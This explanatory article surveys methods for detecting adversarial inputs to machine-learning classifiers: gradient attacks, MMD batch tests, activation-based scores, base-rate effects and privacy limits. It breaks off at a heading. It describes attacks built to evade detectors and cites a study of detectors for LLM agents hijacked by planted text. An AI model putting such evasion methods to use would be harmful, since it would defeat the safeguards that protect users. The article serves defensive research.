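# Detecting adversarial inputs to machine-learning classifiers, including inputs that must stay private

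## What adversarial inputs are and what a detector is asked to do

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, a photograph by the kind of object in it, or a file as malware or harmless software. To build one with machine learning, developers supply labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained classifier can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial ones. An adversarial input (many papers write "adversarial example") is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered, at the time of use, so that a trained classifier gives a wrong answer. A detector is a procedure that flags or rejects such inputs.

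Most research limits how much the attacker may alter an input. Researchers choose a way to measure the distance between inputs and a perturbation size r, the largest distance allowed. If x is an original input with correct class y, then an adversarial input is any x′ within distance r of x that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, or the Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values; for a file, it may be the number of items added. The limit stands in for the requirement that the alteration not change what the input really is, which is harder to write down. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes that requirement in its definition of an adversarial input, which must change the machine's answer but not a human annotator's, and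 must be close to the original in the features the human uses. Nobody can compute those features, so experiments use r instead.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Well before the current wave of research, spammers disguised common spam words or added words typical of legitimate mail to get past filters. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the idea to theoretical work of 1988 and to studies of spam filters from 2004 on. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method that uses the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's output changes as each feature of the input changes. An attacker who follows the gradient finds the most damaging small alteration without guesswork.

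In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. The classifiers used counts of about 100 keywords that mark the objects inside a file. Deleting an object tends to break a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only increase the counts. The researchers set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files as malicious, then measured how much malware it missed. A linear support vector machine, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its counts, missed almost all the malware after 5 to 10 keywords were added. Neural networks missed much less at first, because their output was nearly flat around many malicious files and so gave the attack no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless ones,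 the attack worked on the networks too.

The other group worked on images and gave adversarial examples their name. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would make a network put an image in a wrong class they had chosen. They report that the search succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the changes were practically invisible and the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Some altered images also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on different data. This property, called transfer, matters to attackers because they can prepare an input on their own model and then use it on someone else's.

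Attacks outside the laboratory are often cruder. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers' demonstrations of printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are web pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any mathematical optimisation. A detector that recognises only the traces of gradient methods would be of limited use against such attacks.

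### Why small changes are enough

A linear classifier makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose it has 1,000 features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.1. An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts 0.01 from every feature with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to every feature with a negative one. Each change moves the score by a trifling 0.001 on average, but all 1,000 push the same way:

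shift in score = r × mean absolute weight × number of features = 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0

An input that scored +0.6 now scores −0.4, so its class changes. If the features are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, no pixel has changed by more than two or three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes of the same size have far less effect. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, most of the effects cancel. With every weight at 0.1 in size, the typical shift is about 0.001 × √1,000, or roughly 0.03. The attacker's changes therefore have about 30 times the effect of random ones here, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of features.

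In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived the formula and argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are designed to behave almost linearly. They used this idea to develop the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes very little computation. It computes the gradient of the classifier's training error with respect to the input once, then moves every feature by r in the direction that increases the error. With r = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. On a photograph, r = 0.007 was enough to change a large network's answer.

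The linear argument is open to doubt as an account of deep networks. Its main assumption is that a network is linear in the region around an input, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. The original and adversarial inputs lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The formula remains exact for linear classifiers, but for deep networks it is better treated as a good method for constructing attacks than as an explanation of why they work.

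### Poisoned data and merely unusual inputs

In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding mislabelled examples to the training data, so the finished classifier is defective. An adversarial input does not change the classifier. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, places poisoning at training time and evasion, the use of adversarial inputs, at test time. The distinction determines what a defender should inspect, because a poisoned classifier can misclassify a clean input, and inspecting that input will not reveal the cause. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the inputs to be misclassified. *When Not to Classify* (2017) lists reverse engineering as a further type of attack, in which someone sends a classifier many queries to learn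 its decision rule. The attacker may then use that rule to craft an adversarial input, but the queries themselves need not fool the classifier.

An input can be unusual without an attacker being involved. A photograph taken in fog or a scan from a new model of scanner may differ from everything in the training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and classifiers often get them wrong. But Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments show that very unusual inputs can cause fewer errors than inputs an attack has altered only slightly. When random noise made the digits hardly readable, 51% of the answers were still correct. For one small network, an attack that changed pixels by an average of 0.058 caused errors on every image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused none.

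So a detector that only measures how unusual an input is will flag the foggy photograph, which is not adversarial, and may pass an adversarial input that is close to ordinary data. Biggio and colleagues added their extra term, which pulled malicious files towards harmless ones, to make the attack look ordinary.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know nothing about the detector, perhaps not even that it exists, and try to fool only the classifier. Such an attacker may still know the classifier well, since many classifiers are public and anyone can download one and compute its gradients. These attacks are the easiest to detect because they aren't designed to evade a detector. Vassilev and colleagues remark that the field has a history of defences that worked against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

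At the other extreme, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the parameters of the classifier and the detector, the training data, and the threshold for raising an alarm. The attacker can then search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector at once. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the detector an adaptive attack and regard it as the decisive test of a detector.

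An attacker between these has only the classifier's answers, and mounts a query attack by sending inputs and reading the results. Some services return a confidence for every class, and the attacker can estimate the gradient from small changes in those numbers. Others return only the winning class, so the attacker searches along the boundary where the answer changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also use the answers to build a copy of the classifier. In one of Biggio and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker knew the classifier's features and type but not its trained parameters. The attacker labelled 100 files by querying the target, trained a substitute on them and attacked the substitute. The evasions succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge, so keeping the parameters secret gave the defender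 very little protection.

### Where a detector sits and what counts as success

A detector can run before the classifier and examine only the inputs, singly or in batches. It can also run inside the classifier and read the values that the intermediate layers compute. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' survey includes both separate modules that work without reference to any particular classifier and small detecting networks attached to the classifier itself. A third kind of detector records each user's queries and looks for the long runs of near-identical inputs that query attacks tend to produce. It misses an attacker who prepares the input on a private copy of the classifier and sends it only once.

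Tramèr (2022) defines the task in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He treats the classifier and detector as one program that returns either a class or a rejection. The program succeeds on a clean input x if it classifies x correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered input within distance r of x. Rejecting the clean input counts as a failure, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

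Researchers usually report a weaker result, the detector's error rates on a particular collection of clean and adversarial inputs. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it lets through. Published figures are comparable only if researchers agree on which inputs count as adversarial. Altered inputs that the classifier still gets right are failed attacks, and including them changes the false-negative rate.

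Most detectors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more false negatives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught, which is one minus the false-negative rate, against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In use, though, a detector runs at one threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice.

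### When attacks are rare

When adversarial inputs are rare, a detector needs a very low false-positive rate, or most of its alarms will be false. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of the adversarial inputs and flags 5% of the clean ones. The detector raises 95 true alarms and, from the 999,900 clean inputs, 49,995 false ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real.

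| Adversarial inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, which has to fall to about one clean input in 10,000 before half the alarms are real. Even catching every attack would hardly raise that share.

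Security engineers have long known this. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that an intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, and argues that the field still has no clear idea how low. The problem still catches developers by surprise. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, an excess they later traced to the base rate.

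This problem is easy to miss on standard test sets because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations in a neighbouring field, the detection of AI agents taken over by text an attacker has planted. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they trained had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks were 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alarms were real, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. The ROC curve doesn't show this because neither of its axes depends on how common attacks are.

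The base rate also depends on where the detector sits. In the phishing case, a first system had already narrowed the stream to 4,600 uncertain samples, 100 of them known to be adversarial. Assuming the other 4,500 were clean, the detector from the example would raise 95 true alarms and 225 false ones on these samples. About 30% of the alarms would be real, and human analysts could manage the workload.

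All of this assumes that whoever runs the detector may look at the inputs, which is often not allowed. A hospital may want an outside company's classifier to read its scans, but a leak would expose intimate facts about patients that nobody can take back. A bank has the same problem with its customers' transactions, and law or contract may forbid either of them to share the data at all. The hospital could run the detector itself, but a detector that reads the classifier's internal layers needs access to the classifier, which the company may be just as unwilling to share. False alarms make the privacy problem worse if people have to review what the detector flags. For example, at a 5% false-positive rate, analysts would open 49,995 harmless records to find 95 adversarial ones. Cryptography and related tools allow some calculations on data that stay hidden, but the detector can then use only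 the calculations those tools support.

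## Comparing a batch of inputs with trusted data

Photographs altered by the same method may share statistical traits that show up in a batch of a hundred, even if no single photograph looks unusual. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to build a detector. The defender keeps a set of trusted clean inputs, collects incoming inputs into a batch, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. The test needs no examples of attacks and, in its original form, no access to the classifier.

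The argument for this approach is that a classifier learns the distribution of each class from its training data, and would classify adversarial inputs correctly if they followed that distribution. It misclassifies them, so they must follow a different one, and a test that can detect any difference given enough data will detect this one. This argument has a gap, because classifiers also misclassify ordinary inputs, and a batch of those inputs would differ from the training data with no attacker involved. The argument also doesn't establish how much data is enough, which has to be determined by experiment.

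### Measuring the distance between two sets

Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of data. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Theirs was the Gaussian kernel, which gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the Euclidean distance between them grows:

k(a, b) = exp(−distance² / 2w²)

Here w is the kernel width, which sets how quickly similarity fades. For m trusted inputs x and n incoming inputs y, the squared MMD is

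MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The sum over pairs of x gives the average similarity within the trusted set, and the sum over pairs of y gives the same for the incoming batch. The last sum, over mixed pairs, gives the average similarity between the two sets, and the formula subtracts it twice. If both sets follow the same distribution, an incoming input is about as similar to the trusted inputs as to the other inputs in the batch, so the terms nearly cancel. If the batch follows a different distribution, the similarity between the sets is lower than the average similarity within them, and the MMD is larger.

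The test can only detect differences at distances comparable to the width w, so a badly chosen width ruins it. For two inputs at distance 10, the similarity is practically 0 with w = 1, 0.61 with w = 10, and 0.995 with w = 100. At a very small width, every input is similar only to itself, so the squared MMD equals 1/m + 1/n whatever the inputs are. At a very large width, all inputs are similar to each other and the MMD is close to 0.

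### Setting the threshold by shuffling

The MMD between two finite sets is almost never exactly zero, so the defender has to know how large it gets by chance. The permutation test finds out from the data:

1. Compute the MMD between the m trusted inputs and the n incoming ones. Call it a.
2. Pool all m + n inputs, shuffle them, and deal them into new groups of m and n. Compute the MMD between these groups and call it b.
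3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Grosse and colleagues resampled 10,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles in which b is at least as large as a. This share is the p-value. Raise an alarm if it is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

If the incoming batch is clean, the original grouping is just another random grouping, so *a* is among the top 5% of values about 5% of the time. The chosen level is therefore the false-positive rate, meaning the share of clean batches that trigger an alarm. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes the comparison backwards. It treats a shuffle with *b* above *a* as grounds for an alarm, when many such shuffles mean that the batch looks clean.

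It is tempting to skip the shuffling and fix a threshold for the MMD in advance, especially where each calculation is slow, as it is on encrypted data. The formula shows why this can go wrong. Suppose both sets are clean and let s be the mean kernel similarity between two different clean inputs. Of the m² pairs in the trusted set, m pair an input with itself and have similarity 1, while the rest average s. The trusted set's term is therefore s + (1 − s)/m on average. By the same reasoning, the batch's term is s + (1 − s)/n. The mixed pairs contain no self-comparisons, so they average s and the formula subtracts 2s. What remains is

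average MMD² for two clean sets = (1/m + 1/n)(1 − s)

With 120 trusted inputs, a batch of 50 and s = 0.5, this is 0.0283 × 0.5 = 0.0142. Taking the square root gives an MMD of about 0.12, even when nothing is wrong with the batch.

| Trusted inputs | Incoming batch | Average MMD² when clean (s = 0.5) | Typical MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.03 |
| 120 | 50 | 0.0142 | 0.12 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.0542 | 0.23 |
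| 120 | 1 | 0.5042 | 0.71 |

A developer who calibrated on sets of 1,000 might see values near 0.03 for clean data and set the threshold at 0.05. With 120 trusted inputs and batches of 50, that detector would then flag almost every clean batch. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the offset, so the average for clean data becomes zero. The values still vary more in small batches, so the right threshold still depends on m and n. The permutation test solves both problems because every shuffled grouping has the same sizes as the original.

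### How many inputs the test needs

Grosse and colleagues tried the test on handwritten digits, on Android apps described by 955 yes-or-no features, and on a small medical data set with five measurements per patient. They counted a batch size as sufficient only if all 200 repetitions of the test raised an alarm. On clean data, about 5% of repetitions raised an alarm.

| Attack | Digits | Android apps | Medical data |
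|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Saliency map (alters a few chosen features) | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on support vector machines | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| Attack on decision trees | not detected with 500 | 50 | 50 |

About 50 inputs were enough in most cases, but many of these attacks were easy to detect. On the digits, the fast gradient sign method used r = 0.275, a change that people can see. On the Android apps, this method and the attack on support vector machines both turned yes-or-no features into fractions, which a defender could catch with a one-line check. The test could not detect the decision-tree attack on digits, which altered one pixel on average. Its images had an MMD of 0.100 from the training data, slightly less than the 0.105 for untouched test images.

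The same measurements show that a high MMD does not always mean an attack. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306 and blurring them gave 1.021, compared with 0.603 for the fast gradient sign images. A batch from a badly focused scanner would therefore be flagged more readily than a batch of these adversarial images. The values must have been rescaled, because one of them is 2.159 and a Gaussian kernel cannot give even a squared MMD above 2, so they can be compared only with each other.

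Grosse and colleagues also tried sorting inputs by class and testing each class separately. On the Android apps, this cut the number of inputs needed to detect the fast gradient sign method from 50 to 10. A defender can only sort by the class the classifier assigns, since the true class is unknown, and it is unclear whether this helps for the digits. According to the text, sorting by assigned class gave the better results, but in the accompanying table it missed the decision-tree attack that sorting by true class caught.

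Carlini and Wagner then repeated the test with an attack that changed the images less. Like Szegedy and colleagues' attack, it searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class, and it ignored the detector. The MMD test still missed the altered digits in batches of 100. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it missed the altered images even with all 10,000 test images in the batch. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification before they could detect adversarial inputs.

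### A kernel that looks at features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and blamed it on how earlier researchers had used the test. They objected mainly to using the Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, and a simple calculation supports them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If any two clean pictures differ by 0.25 in every value, and the kernel width equals the distance between them, their similarity is 0.607. Altering one of them by 8/255 in every value, in directions unrelated to the pictures, lowers the similarity only to 0.602. Two altered pictures have a similarity of 0.597, so the squared MMD is 0.607 + 0.597 − 2 × 0.602, or about 0.00004 when calculated from the unrounded similarities. That is about 300 times less than chance alone gives for sets of 120 and 50 pictures. Real attacks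 leave less random patterns, but a test on pixels still starts from a very weak signal.

Gao and colleagues instead compare the values that pictures produce in the classifier's second-to-last layer, where pictures of the same kind of object cluster together and adversarial pictures land in unusual places. Their kernel multiplies the pixel similarity by a blend of the similarity of these values and a small constant. Training adjusts the constant and the two kernel widths to maximise the squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, so that the difference stands out from the noise. The test requires the classifier as well as the inputs.

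Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial pictures, tested it on 100 fresh subsets, and repeated the process 20 times. With r = 8/255 and batches of 500, their test had the highest detection rate of all the tests they compared, against each of six attacks. Its false-positive rate stayed near the intended 5%, at 5.3% and 4.9% on two further image collections. A run took 12.5 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the plain Gaussian test. The defender must also set aside part of the suspicious data for tuning, and if that takes 500 pictures, an attack has to be well under way before the test can begin.

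They also built attacks against the test itself. When the attack aimed only to lower the detection statistic, 89% of the resulting pictures still fooled the classifier. When it aimed both to lower the statistic and to fool the classifier, 61% did, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack. The test detected both sets. But they designed the attacks against a kernel with fixed settings, arguing that nobody can know in advance how the defender's kernel will adapt to the batch. An attacker who could simulate that tuning might do better.

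Gao and colleagues also considered dependence between inputs. Shuffling assumes that each input is drawn independently, but an attacker may make several adversarial pictures from one original. When they compared sets from the same attack, they found a false difference more than 5% of the time using an ordinary version of the test. They replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each input's contribution by a random weight that partly depends on the previous one. They report that this brought the false alarm rate back to normal. However, the setting they chose gives successive weights a correlation of e⁻⁵, or 0.007. The weights were practically independent, so it is hard to see how the method could have corrected for much dependence.

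The result improves on the pixel test but doesn't quite overturn Carlini and Wagner's. With no defence in place, their altered CIFAR-10 pictures lay at an average Euclidean distance of about 0.17 from the originals. Changing every value by up to 8/255 allows a distance of up to 1.74, about ten times as much if both teams scaled brightness from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues tested a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only within their own larger limits, so it remains unknown whether their kernel would have detected the smaller changes.

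### Comparing spread as well as averages

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, reran Gao and colleagues' test with half the perturbation (r = 4/255) and much smaller batches. The test detected 83% of adversarial batches of 50, but only 29% of batches of 10. They attributed the weakness to the MMD, which mostly reflects whether the centres of two distributions differ. Adversarial inputs can differ from clean ones in spread while having almost the same centre.

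The remedy from Zhou and colleagues can be written in terms of the MMD formula. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is one minus the average similarity between pairs of distinct members. The first measure is the squared difference between the spread of the trusted set and that of the batch. A second measure adds random noise to each input several times, records how the classifier's features change, and compares those changes between the two sets. It should detect adversarial inputs because they tend to lie near a boundary between classes, where small disturbances have more effect. The full test combines both measures, giving less weight to information they share, and sets its threshold by permutation.

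| Batch size | Gao and colleagues' test | Zhou and colleagues' combined test | Combined test, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 100% | 82% |
| 20 | 49% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The adaptive attack was much more effective against the spread measure alone, cutting its detection rate for batches of 10 from 100% to 19%. Attackers can evidently control spread, and the combined test remained effective because the response to noise was harder to disguise. The detector's developers designed these attacks themselves, and later attackers may find better ones.

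*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) also uses the MMD to train a denoiser, a network that cleans up images. The method first tunes the MMD to separate clean from adversarial inputs, then trains the denoiser to reduce that MMD while keeping the classifier's answers correct.

### Mixed batches and single inputs

So far every adversarial batch has been adversarial throughout. An attacker who sends a few altered inputs amid normal traffic is much harder to catch, as Grosse and colleagues already found in 2017. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect in batches of 50, using an attack that made no attempt to evade the test:

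| Adversarial inputs in a batch of 50 | Gao and colleagues' test | Spread measure alone | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 78% | 35% |
| 0 | 4% | 6% | 4% |

Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm about as often on batches with 10 adversarial inputs among 50 as on clean batches. The spread measure did best on these mixed batches, but the adaptive attack defeated it most easily.

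In the earlier example, a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of them adversarial. Testing them in batches of 50 takes 20,000 tests. If all the adversarial inputs arrive together, they fill two batches, and a good test catches both. If they arrive scattered, about 100 batches contain one each and are 98% clean. A test at the 5% level would then flag perhaps five of those batches by chance, along with roughly 1,000 clean batches containing 50,000 inputs. A stricter level reduces false alarms but needs more computation. For example, a p-value of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 shuffles plus the original grouping. The analyst also can't tell from an alarm which of the 50 inputs caused it.

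Grosse and colleagues also proposed a method for single inputs. They trained a classifier, crafted adversarial inputs against it, and then trained a new classifier on both clean and adversarial inputs, with an extra outlier class for the adversarial ones. On digits, the new classifier caught 99.8% of fast gradient sign images at r = 0.2 and 84% of saliency-map images, while flagging about 0.5% of clean digits. Detection depended heavily on which attacks were in the training data. A classifier trained only on fast gradient sign images caught under 10% of saliency-map images, though one trained on saliency-map images also detected fast gradient sign images well. On the Android apps, the method gave no protection against the fast gradient sign method.

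Carlini and Wagner also tested the outlier class. After training on images from their own attack, the classifier detected 98.5% of new adversarial digits when the attacker ignored the defence. When they attacked the new classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to an image had to grow by only 10%. On CIFAR-10, even when the attacker ignored the defence, catching 70% of the adversarial images meant flagging 40% of the clean ones.

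Zhang and colleagues introduced the expected perturbation score in 2023 to compare a single input, rather than a batch, with trusted data. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images. The detector adds noise to the input many times and averages the directions in which the model would move the noisy copies to make them more typical of clean data. It then uses the MMD to compare this average with the averages for trusted inputs. Zhou and colleagues point out that detectors of this kind do not explicitly control the false-positive rate, unlike a permutation test on a batch. They also point out that adaptive attacks built on diffusion models can defeat this detector.

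## Reading the classifier's internal activity

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Gao and colleagues improved the batch test by comparing activations as well as pixels, but their test still needed a batch. Other researchers use activations to score one input at a time. An adversarial input is close to its original at the first layer but ends up in the wrong class at the last, so its activations in between may differ from those of ordinary inputs in either class.

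### A small network trained on activations

The most direct approach is to train a second network to distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones using the classifier's activations. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier as usual and froze its parameters. They then made an adversarial version of every training image and trained a small detector network on both the clean and adversarial images. The detector takes the activations from one of the classifier's layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the input is adversarial. The obvious threshold for flagging an input is 0.5, but a defender can choose another.

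The detector's probability assumes that half of all inputs are adversarial, as they were in training. If the detector is accurate for that mix, an output of 0.9 means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. In a stream with 100 adversarial inputs per million, the odds are about 10,000 times lower, so the same output means a probability of about 0.09%. Setting the threshold from the false-positive rate on clean inputs is safer.

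The detector's performance also depends on the attacks in its training data. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, researchers who built a similar detector found that training it on one perturbation size did not generalize to others, especially smaller ones. Metzen and colleagues also trained on inputs made to fool the detector itself. But Carlini and Wagner later found that, against a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones.

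### Distance from the training data

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) combines two scores. The kernel density score is the average Gaussian kernel similarity between the input's activations in the last hidden layer and those of training inputs in the assigned class. This is the between-set average from the MMD formula, computed on activations for a batch of one. A low score means that the input's activations are far from those of the training inputs in that class.

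Their other score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in the network. If dropout stays on while the network classifies the same input many times, the answers vary, especially for inputs near a boundary between classes. This score can therefore catch an adversarial input that passes the density check because it lies close to the wrong class's training data. A linear classifier trained on harmless and adversarial examples combines the two scores, and the defender sets a threshold on the result. Feinman and colleagues claimed an AUROC of 0.9 or more in some cases, counting both clean and randomly noisy inputs as harmless. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, objects that the method needs a network with dropout, which many newer designs lack.

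Kernel density treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, corrected for this with the Mahalanobis distance. They recorded the activations f(x) of every training input, computed the mean μ_c for each class c, and computed one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around their class means. The suspicion score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

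D(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that differs from the class mean by 10 in the first activation has a score of 10²/10² = 1, which is ordinary. An input that differs by 5 in the second has a score of 5²/1² = 25. The second input is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance but far more suspicious, because clean inputs hardly vary in that activation.

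Lee and colleagues computed this score at several layers and took a weighted sum, with weights from a classifier trained on example inputs. Before scoring each input, they moved it a small step in the direction that reduced its distance, and found that this separated normal from abnormal inputs better. They set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on clean CIFAR-10 images. On one network, they claimed to catch 95.8% of inputs from Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 82.9% for the dimensionality method described below. They also claimed that weights tuned on the fast gradient sign method worked against more complex attacks.

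The same score flagged 96.4% of photographs of house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Lee and colleagues presented this as an advantage, since one detector covers both unusual and adversarial inputs. However, a flag doesn't show which of the two kinds an input is.

Their explanation of why the score works is less well supported. They argued that if each class's activations followed a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, class probabilities would take the form that the network's last layer already uses. Other distributions can also produce that form, so the match doesn't show that the activations are Gaussian. Their better evidence was that assigning images to the nearest class mean worked about as well as the original classifier. But *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version of the score without separate class means detected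 adversarial inputs about as well, so distance from a particular class seems to matter less than their explanation implies.

### How quickly neighbours accumulate

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, showed that density can fail to distinguish adversarial points from normal ones. In their example, a normal point and an adversarial point each had 50 nearby neighbours, with the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The points differed in how quickly the number of neighbours grew with distance.

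This rate reveals the dimension of the surrounding data. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by four, and in m dimensions by 2 to the power m. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates m from the distances d₁ to d_k between an input and its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(dᵢ / d_k)]

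With four neighbours, the calculation gives:

| Distances | ln(dᵢ / d₄) | Average | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | −0.288, −0.134, −0.051, 0 | −0.118 | 8.5 |

In 1.7 dimensions, about 61% of the neighbours within distance 4 would also lie within distance 3, compared with about 9% in 8.5 dimensions. The input in the second row has no neighbours closer than 3 and then four at nearly the same distance, which fits the estimate of 8.5. The estimates depend only on the ratios between distances, so multiplying every distance by ten would change neither.

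The second pattern suggests an adversarial input because clean inputs vary in relatively few ways and lie close to a low-dimensional surface. An attacker can change every pixel and push an input off that surface. Even the closest clean inputs are then fairly far away, and many are at nearly the same distance. Ma and colleagues add that these neighbours probably come from several classes, which raises the estimated dimension further. In their illustration, the estimate was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial point.

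For each layer, the detector compares an input's activations with those of a random sample of training inputs and makes an estimate from the nearest neighbours, using as few as 20 from a sample of 100. A second classifier, trained on clean, noisy and adversarial inputs, combines the estimates into a score, and the defender sets a threshold on that score. The noisy inputs are altered by the same amount as the adversarial ones, so the second classifier can't tell them apart by the size of the alteration alone. The estimates are rough. With 20 neighbours, chance alone typically shifts them by about a quarter, even when the data fit the model perfectly. Finding neighbours also requires many comparisons, which would take a lot of computation on encrypted inputs.

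Ma and colleagues called their results preliminary, but claimed that the method generally beat earlier scores against five attacks on three data sets, and that training on a simple attack could help detect complex ones. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that the method was ineffective on adversarial inputs crafted on a different network. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) report another weakness in *A Few Large Shifts*. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps while staying within distance r of the original. The method's AUROC was 0.98 when the training data included this attack, but 0.53 when they didn't, which is barely better than guessing.

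### Inconsistency between layers

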